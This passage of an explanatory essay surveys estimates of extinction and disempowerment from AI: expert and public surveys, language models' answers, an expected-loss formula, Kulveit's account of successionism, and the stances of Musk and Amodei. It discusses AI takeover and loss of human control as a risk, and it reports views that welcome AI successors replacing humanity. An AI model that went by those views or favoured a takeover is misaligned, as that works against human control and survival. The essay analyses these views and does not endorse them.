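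Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams were over-represented. Palisade itself admits that the sample is not representative. The interviews show that some people who know the technology well are seriously afraid of it, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

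### Does 10 per cent mean extinction?

Most of these questions combine extinction with disempowerment, as does Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent. A combined answer doesn't show how likely the respondent thinks extinction is. Two researchers could both answer 10 per cent, even if one puts extinction at 9 per cent and survival without power at 1 per cent, while the other puts extinction at 1 per cent and survival without power at 9 per cent.

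An expert's estimate can be much higher for an AI takeover than for human extinction. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal human extinction in about a quarter of cases. Together, those figures imply roughly a 9 per cent chance of a takeover in the next decade that ends in extinction (0.35 × 0.25).

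Respondents also disagree about what disempowerment is. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10 per cent and thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, but said the future might still be good. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of their values. By the definitions used here, that future would be replacement, and also disempowerment if the successors had taken over permanently. Some respondents who expected much the same future therefore gave survey answers that made them seem to disagree about it.

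### What does the public think?

In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful.

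The 53 per cent is a share of people, not a probability, so it doesn't mean that Americans think humanity has a 53 per cent chance of being destroyed, or that they are five times as worried as AI researchers. "Somewhat likely" might mean 60 per cent to one person and 15 per cent to another. The poll is good evidence that most Americans don't dismiss the possibility, but poor evidence of how probable they think it is.

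Before the talks at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, an audience of non-specialists answered a question very similar to AI Impacts', and their mean answer was 50.5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives several reasons why this was higher than the researchers' answers. People who choose to spend an evening on the subject are likely to be worried already. The Harvard question asked about AI developing "unimpeded", and the audience picked ranges such as 40–60 per cent instead of writing their own numbers. AI had also advanced considerably since 2023.

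### What do language models answer?

In November 2026 Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times for each setting. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their answers varied far less than people's do. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88 per cent of their answers, chosen from a list that also included misuse, competition and accidents.

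Kauk doesn't regard the models' answers as independent judgements. The models learned from human writing, including earlier surveys, and their developers then trained them to respond in certain ways. Almost a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. At least half of the models came out before AI Impacts published its latest median, so those can't simply have repeated it. But 10 per cent was already a common figure in the debate.

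More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave somewhat higher answers, rising from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Better reasoning might lead to higher estimates, or these models might only have absorbed more of the writing of people who are concerned about the risk. The 241 answers largely repeat the opinions of people already in the debate, so they shouldn't be counted as 241 extra expert opinions. They could still affect public opinion, since someone who asks a chatbot about the risk will probably get a moderate, confident-looking figure that human experts have never agreed on.

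### What can a probability of extinction mean?

A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI is expressing a degree of confidence. They think extinction is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Repeated draws could test the odds for the ball, but no such test is possible for extinction because humanity can build its first superintelligence only once.

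A forecaster's accuracy can be tested over many events. If they give a 10 per cent chance to each of a hundred different events, about ten should happen. But extinction is a single event, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened. Survival would be only weak evidence about who was right. Suppose two forecasters seem equally trustworthy now, and one puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent while the other puts it at 10 per cent. If people are still alive in 2100, the odds in favour of the first forecaster will have risen only from even to 1.1 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90).

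Forecasters can be tested on events that happen sooner, such as the Olympiad medal, but people who are good at predicting AI's capabilities may not be good at predicting its effects on people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the 2023 survey, warns that experts' forecasts are not a reliable guide to the truth. AI Impacts gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. People used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys have shown that this is false. Governments also have to decide how strictly to regulate AI, and every such decision depends on an estimate of how dangerous AI is, even if nobody states it.

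Those are good reasons to ask, but not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement. For many decisions, the rough size of the risk matters more than the exact figure. An airline would ground an aircraft with a 1 or 10 per cent chance of crashing, but not one with a chance of one in 30 million. A rough estimate is therefore useful only if it can at least rule out a risk that small. The surveys make it hard to cite experts as grounds for calling the danger negligible, but they can't show whether the experts have overestimated it.

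### What have surveys left out?

No large survey appears to ask people separately how likely they think coexistence, merging and replacement are. Tegmark's online survey came closest, but it asked what sort of future people wanted, and its respondents chose to take part. AI Impacts has asked researchers to divide 100 per cent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians from the 2016 round of 20 per cent for extremely good and 5 per cent for extremely bad. In later rounds, many of the researchers who expected good outcomes on balance still gave at least 5 per cent to extremely bad ones. But one researcher could take "extremely good" to mean a free society of biological humans, while another could take it to mean a galaxy of happy uploads.

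If researchers put the risk at 10 per cent, the remaining 90 per cent includes coexistence, but also futures in which everyone has willingly become posthuman and futures in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence. It is therefore not their estimate of the chance of coexistence. To find out what researchers expect, a survey would need one question on whether biological humans will be alive at a given date, say 2100, and another on who will be making the important decisions.

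## Do optimists about AI take extinction less seriously?

People can be optimistic about AI in at least three ways. A low-risk optimist thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. A great-future optimist thinks life will become extremely good if humanity survives. A successor optimist thinks that if AI systems outlived humanity, they would carry on most of what matters about people. Low-risk and successor optimism give a person reason to worry less about extinction, but great-future optimism gives them reason to worry more.

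Many people hold one of these views without the others. Stock, a low-risk optimist, worked out in detail how AI might kill everyone and then explained why he didn't expect it to. Moravec, a successor optimist, was content for humans to fade away because machines would inherit the Earth. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with today's techniques would almost certainly kill everyone, but that people could have a wonderful future if they avoided this.

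### How optimism changes the expected loss

A simple formula separates the three:

expected loss = probability of extinction × value of the future × share of that value lost

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and the future is worth 100 points. If nothing valuable outlives humanity, the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 × 1 = 10 points. If successors preserve 90 per cent of the value, extinction destroys only a tenth of it, and the expected loss falls to 1 point. The table shows the expected loss when each figure changes alone and when all three change together.

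| Point of view | Probability | Value of the future | Share lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 100 | 100% | 10 |
| Low-risk optimist | 1% | 100 | 100% | 1 |
| Great-future optimist | 10% | 1,000 | 100% | 100 |
| Successor optimist | 10% | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| All three | 1% | 1,000 | 10% | 1 |

The low-risk optimist and the successor optimist both expect to lose 1 point, but different evidence would change their minds. If tests showed that developers could not control their most capable systems, the low-risk optimist might go back to a 10 per cent probability. The successor optimist already accepts that probability, and would become more worried if they learned that machines can't be conscious.

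The successor optimist's figure is probably too low, because it assumes that an AI that caused extinction would be a good successor. In most extinction scenarios, developers have failed to align the AI or somebody has misused it. Such an AI seems less likely to value friendship or anyone's happiness than one carefully designed as an heir. If there were an even chance that the successors would preserve 90 per cent of the value or none of it, extinction would destroy 55 per cent of the value on average (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100), and the expected loss would be 5.5 points.

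Successors also can't make up for the deaths of people already alive. If those people's remaining lives account for 5 of the 100 points, and successors preserve 90 per cent of the other 95, extinction destroys 14.5 points and the expected loss is 1.45. Anyone who thinks human survival has a value no successor could replace will put the loss higher.

### Why a better future makes extinction worse

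Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes great-future optimism about as far as it can go. It imagines people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. With about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and 10 billion people living around each, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at once. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling it would prevent about 30 trillion lives. Bostrom thought the number would be far larger if minds could run on computers.

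Bostrom concluded from those numbers that avoiding extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, though they may seem to favor speed. A delay loses only the time that passes, while extinction loses all the time that would have followed, so he thought cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point could justify a delay of millions of years. He was addressing utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being and count future people as much as present ones. For them, the better the future could be, the more important it is to avoid extinction.

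The conclusion changes for someone who cares only about people already alive. Bostrom noted in 2003 that such a person has more reason to hurry, since they want those people to live long enough to enjoy the good future. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he worked out the consequences, which include being willing to accept a risk of up to 97 per cent. He imagines a magnificent future in both papers, so how much risk a person should accept depends on whose future they are hoping for as well as how good they hope it will be.

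Optimism about how good the future could be can also encourage people to gamble if they believe they must build superintelligence now or never. Suppose a future without superintelligence is worth 20 points, a future with it is worth 100 if humanity survives, and extinction is worth 0. Someone maximising expected value would build it at any extinction risk below 80 per cent, because (1 − 0.80) × 100 = 20. If the future with superintelligence is worth 1,000 points, that limit rises to 98 per cent.

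The effect reverses if people can wait. Halving a 10 per cent risk before building superintelligence gains 5 points if the future is worth 100, but 50 points if it is worth 1,000. Optimists who expect a great future therefore have a strong reason to be patient if they believe waiting is possible, and to take the risk if they believe it isn't.

The blogger Scott Alexander's hopes for the future make him want to delay superintelligence but not give it up. In October 2026 he wrote an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone. Alexander wanted scientists to have the time and resources to solve alignment, but he rejected a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI. He wrote, as quoted by Torres, that such a ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

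### Does describing a good future change people's judgments?

Most people don't calculate expected losses, so they may not respond to a hopeful future in the way the formula suggests. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), which reports experiments with a total of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States.

Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by Parfit, in which people compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so anyone who thinks the second is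 greater must see something especially bad about extinction besides the number of deaths. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because extinction would also prevent all the generations that could have followed.

In their main British experiment, Schubert and colleagues randomly gave people different versions of the question. Among people given no further information, about 23 per cent judged the second difference greater. The figure was about 50 per cent among those reminded to consider the long-term consequences, including the long future that survivors could still have. It was about 77 per cent among those told that humanity, if it avoided extinction, would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way.

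Participants were randomly assigned a version to read, so the different descriptions almost certainly caused the different answers. The most useful comparison is between the reminder and the excellent future, since both groups had reason to think about the long term. The excellent future raised the share by about another 27 percentage points. Some of that increase may have come from certainty, because the reminder group read that humanity could have a long future, while the other group read that it would.

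Two other versions help explain why so few people singled out extinction at first. About 47 per cent thought the second difference was greater when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and about 44 per cent did when it threatened zebras instead of humans. People seem to overlook the lost future because they are thinking about the victims, and a hopeful description reminds them of that future.

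The experiment by Schubert and colleagues is the best evidence that great-future optimism makes extinction seem worse, although it wasn't about AI. They told participants to assume a good future, whereas real optimists believe in one, and they didn't ask how likely participants thought extinction was or what they would sacrifice to prevent it. An advertisement that promises AI cures for every disease might still make viewers less worried about extinction if it also leads them to think that AI is safe. The experiment also didn't vary who would live in the good future. A version in which happy AI systems replaced humanity would directly test successor optimism.

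### What do optimistic researchers expect?

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 2,704 researchers estimated the probabilities of good and bad long-run outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68.3 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48.4 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Of the net pessimists, 58.6 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes. These figures show how often hope and alarm go together, but they can't show whether one causes the other.

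Net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes that much weight less often than other respondents. The share was 48.4 per cent among net optimists and 57.8 per cent among all respondents, which implies about 78 per cent among those who were not net optimists ((57.8 − 0.683 × 48.4) ÷ 0.317 ≈ 78). Some of this gap arises because the answers had to add up to 100, so a researcher who gave 97 per cent to good outcomes had only 3 per cent left for everything else. The question also measured only how likely people thought extinction was. Someone who gave it a 2 per cent chance might still have thought it would be the worst event in history and worth great sacrifices to prevent.

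Extreme hopes and extreme fears may also both come from expecting AI to become very powerful, since weak AI would neither cure most diseases nor kill everyone. In the 2023 survey, 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The average probability of each fell slightly between 2022 and 2023. If optimism simply displaced fear, one would normally rise as the other fell.

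The 2024 survey offers a less direct comparison, between the pace of AI progress researchers wanted and their support for safety research. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 63 per cent said the current pace or a faster one would make them most optimistic about humanity's next five years, and 72 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Assuming that similar people answered the two questions, at least 35 per cent of researchers held both views (63 + 72 − 100), so for many of them enthusiasm about progress doesn't rule out concern about safety.

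A survey by Severin Field suggests that some optimists who see little risk have heard less about the danger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field asked 111 AI experts about their views and their familiarity with safety concepts. Their answers fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. While 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument that misaligned AI would seek power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

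This is only an association. Unfamiliarity might make experts less worried, but experts who find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it, and people who are already worried about extinction may learn the vocabulary for that reason. The same explanations could account for what AI Impacts found in 2023, that researchers who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher probabilities.

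### Do optimists and pessimists have different values?

If optimists cared less about extinction, they should often disagree with pessimists about values. *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026) looked for such disagreements in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. Language models extracted the guests' conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including premises the speaker appeared to take for granted. The models classified each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a claim about causes or a value judgment.

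The guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared pairs of conclusions from different people to identify the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain even if the two people settled their others. Claims about causes accounted for 40.1 per cent of the roots and forecasts for 25.7 per cent. Values accounted for only 11.1 per cent, although they made up 16.6 per cent of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

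The optimists on this podcast seem mainly to think the risk of extinction is low. Their most common argument was that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon. Another was that designed machines would lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. Neither implies that extinction would matter less if it happened.

The analysis describes what people said in public and doesn't show what caused their views. Fridman chose the guests, and people may hide unpopular values when millions might be listening. A successor optimist might speak freely at an invitation-only symposium but talk about cures and productivity on a podcast. The models might also have missed some unstated values, especially any that a guest never hinted at. They did recover many, since 42.5 per cent of the value premises in the whole collection were implicit. Two human reviewers who checked 200 of the arguments found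 nothing that the models had invented.

### Can arguments make people take extinction more seriously?

The Harvard audience described earlier answered the same questions again after the event. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares on the case that advanced AI threatens extinction, about 35 minutes of conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections, and audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that these 89 people's average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. A third gave a higher answer than before, 7 per cent gave a lower one, and the rest didn't change their answer.

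Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This fits the idea that unfamiliarity keeps some people's estimates low. But if unfamiliarity alone made people optimistic, the newcomers should have started with lower estimates than everyone else, and before the event their estimates were much like everyone else's.

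The event probably caused at least some of the change, since little else could have changed so many minds in an hour. But Kestin and Soares had no comparison group who answered twice without hearing the talk, so they couldn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of social pressure or answering again. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. Nobody measured the audience's hopes for the future, so the results can't show whether optimists were harder to persuade.

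The audience's first answers are better evidence that concern doesn't require a high probability. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 43 per cent put the risk below 40 per cent, so at least 36 per cent of the audience held both views.

### Does welcoming replacement relieve distress?

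Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposes a psychological explanation for successor optimism. AI developers may feel tension if they know the arguments for extinction but continue to build more capable systems, because most people want to think of themselves as good and it is painful to believe that your work might kill everyone. Others may grieve because they expect AI to make human achievements obsolete, or want to be on the winning side of history. The belief that replacement would be good removes much of this tension, because developers who might be causing a catastrophe can see themselves as helping a better kind of being to take over.

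Kulveit's claim is mainly about which ideas spread. People constantly recombine old ideas, such as progress, children surpassing their parents and the expansion of moral concern to new groups. He expects the combinations that relieve distress to spread whether or not they are true. He says successionism is only one way to relieve that distress. Developers can also tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

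If he is right, optimism about successors might grow as extinction comes to seem more likely. Suppose a developer once expected extinction to destroy all of the future's value, but now believes that successors would preserve 90 per cent of it. If the developer also raises their estimate of the probability of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected loss still falls from 10 per cent of the future's value to 5 per cent (0.50 × 0.10).

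Researchers could test the hypothesis. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development and to increase as AGI approaches, so successionist views should be more common among those people and become more common over time. The views reported from the "Worthy Successor" symposium are consistent with this, but people who already welcomed replacement may have chosen to work in AI for that reason. Moravec and Minsky defended similar ideas decades before anyone could build such machines. This is evidence against the view having originated in distress about imminent AGI, though such distress might still explain why more people find the view attractive now.

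Researchers could test this better by following AI developers over several years and measuring their distress, expectations and attitude to replacement. If Kulveit's hypothesis is right, distress should come first and fall after people begin to welcome replacement. Psychologists could also run an experiment, telling some people that AI will inevitably replace humanity and others that governments can prevent it. The results would support the hypothesis if the first group became more distressed and more willing to approve of replacement, and if approval then reduced their distress.

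A commenter on Kulveit's post thinks most successionists never feel the fear or sadness that would start the process, because they assume from the start that technological progress is good. Kulveit lists the clash between that assumption and the arguments about risk as one of the tensions, but somebody who has never taken those arguments seriously would have no clash to resolve. The two explanations would suggest different ways to change people's minds. Distressed people might need help facing a frightening possibility, while complacent people would first need a reason to be frightened.

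Even if Kulveit is right about the motive, that wouldn't make successionism false. Arguments such as Shiller's depend on whether machines can be conscious and how much future well-being should count, not on why people find them appealing. Kulveit accepts this, and although he considers successionism false, he sets that question aside to explain why it might spread. Another commenter objects that he should have answered his opponents' arguments before analysing their psychology, and that someone could write a similar post about people who warn of extinction, who might also enjoy being the heroes of the story.

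People's motives for holding a belief matter when others treat its popularity as evidence. If many developers welcome replacement because it makes them feel better, their agreement is weak evidence that replacement would be good. The same caution applies to developers who are sure that AI is safe.

### Musk: a high risk and a welcome successor

Musk's statements combine alarm with optimism about both a great future and AI successors. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI had a 10–20 per cent chance of contributing to human extinction, according to Teslarati, a website that covers his companies. He also predicted that people would lose meaningful control within about ten years, and described a future in which everyone has the best food, homes and medical care. He concluded that it is better to keep building AI and hope for abundance, since nobody can realistically stop it. He said that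 he went from "exhilaration to terror" about AI, sometimes within a single day.

Earlier in the year, Elon Musk had seemed calmer about whether the future would belong to humans or AI. According to the thezvi blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, he predicted that most future intelligence and consciousness would be AI, which he considered good as long as there was intelligence. He thought people could try to give AI the right values but would not control it. The blogger, who is very critical of Musk, concluded that he no longer seemed especially concerned about whether humans survive.

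On 5 October Musk went further, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus took this to mean Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI read it in much the same way. That reading is natural but goes slightly beyond the post, since Musk didn't say that people should die out or that he would want them to. The post does suggest that humanity could count as a success even if its main achievement was to start something else.

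Musk had used the same image in 2014, when he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, and added that this was increasingly probable. His prediction has stayed much the same for twelve years, but he can now describe as success an outcome he once hoped to avoid. Kulveit's hypothesis would predict this change in someone who founded an AI company in the meantime, but one man's remarks can't confirm it. Musk may have changed his mind because of an argument, or written the post without much thought. He also still reported terror in July, months after he had called a mostly artificial future good, which is odd if accepting replacement had relieved his distress.

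Under the formula, Musk's probability of 10–20 per cent gives an expected loss of 10–20 points if nothing valuable outlives humanity, but only 1–2 points if AI preserves 90 per cent of the value. The probability is therefore a poor guide to how bad he thinks the risk is. His statements also serve his commercial interests, since his companies sell AI and robots and benefit when investors expect abundance.

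### Amodei: a high risk and a reason to slow down

Amodei's hopes are at least as high, but he draws a different conclusion from them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that one of his main reasons for focusing on risks was that they were all that stood between people and a fundamentally positive future. *Astronomical Waste* similarly treats how good the future could be as a reason to protect it.

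In September 2026, after one of his researchers had resigned in protest at the danger, Amodei called for slower AI development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to Insider.gr. He didn't call for an end to development, and critics can fairly ask how serious his warning is when he continues to build the technology. But he can consistently urge everyone to slow down together and keep building while others do, if he believes that stopping alone would only leave the lead to less careful companies. That belief is also convenient for a company that earns its money from AI, so his actions would be better evidence of concern if they hurt Anthropic's business.

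Musk and Amodei both expect enormous benefits and call the danger serious, so general optimism can't explain their difference. Part of it may be successor optimism, which Musk now expresses much more openly. They also differ on whether waiting is possible. Musk says nobody can stop AI, which makes the decision close to now or never, while Amodei thinks companies and governments can still influence its pace. Insider.gr reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was open to slowing down, which makes Amodei's view somewhat more plausible. Musk has some influence over who turns out to be right, because his own company is one of those that would have to agree to slow down.
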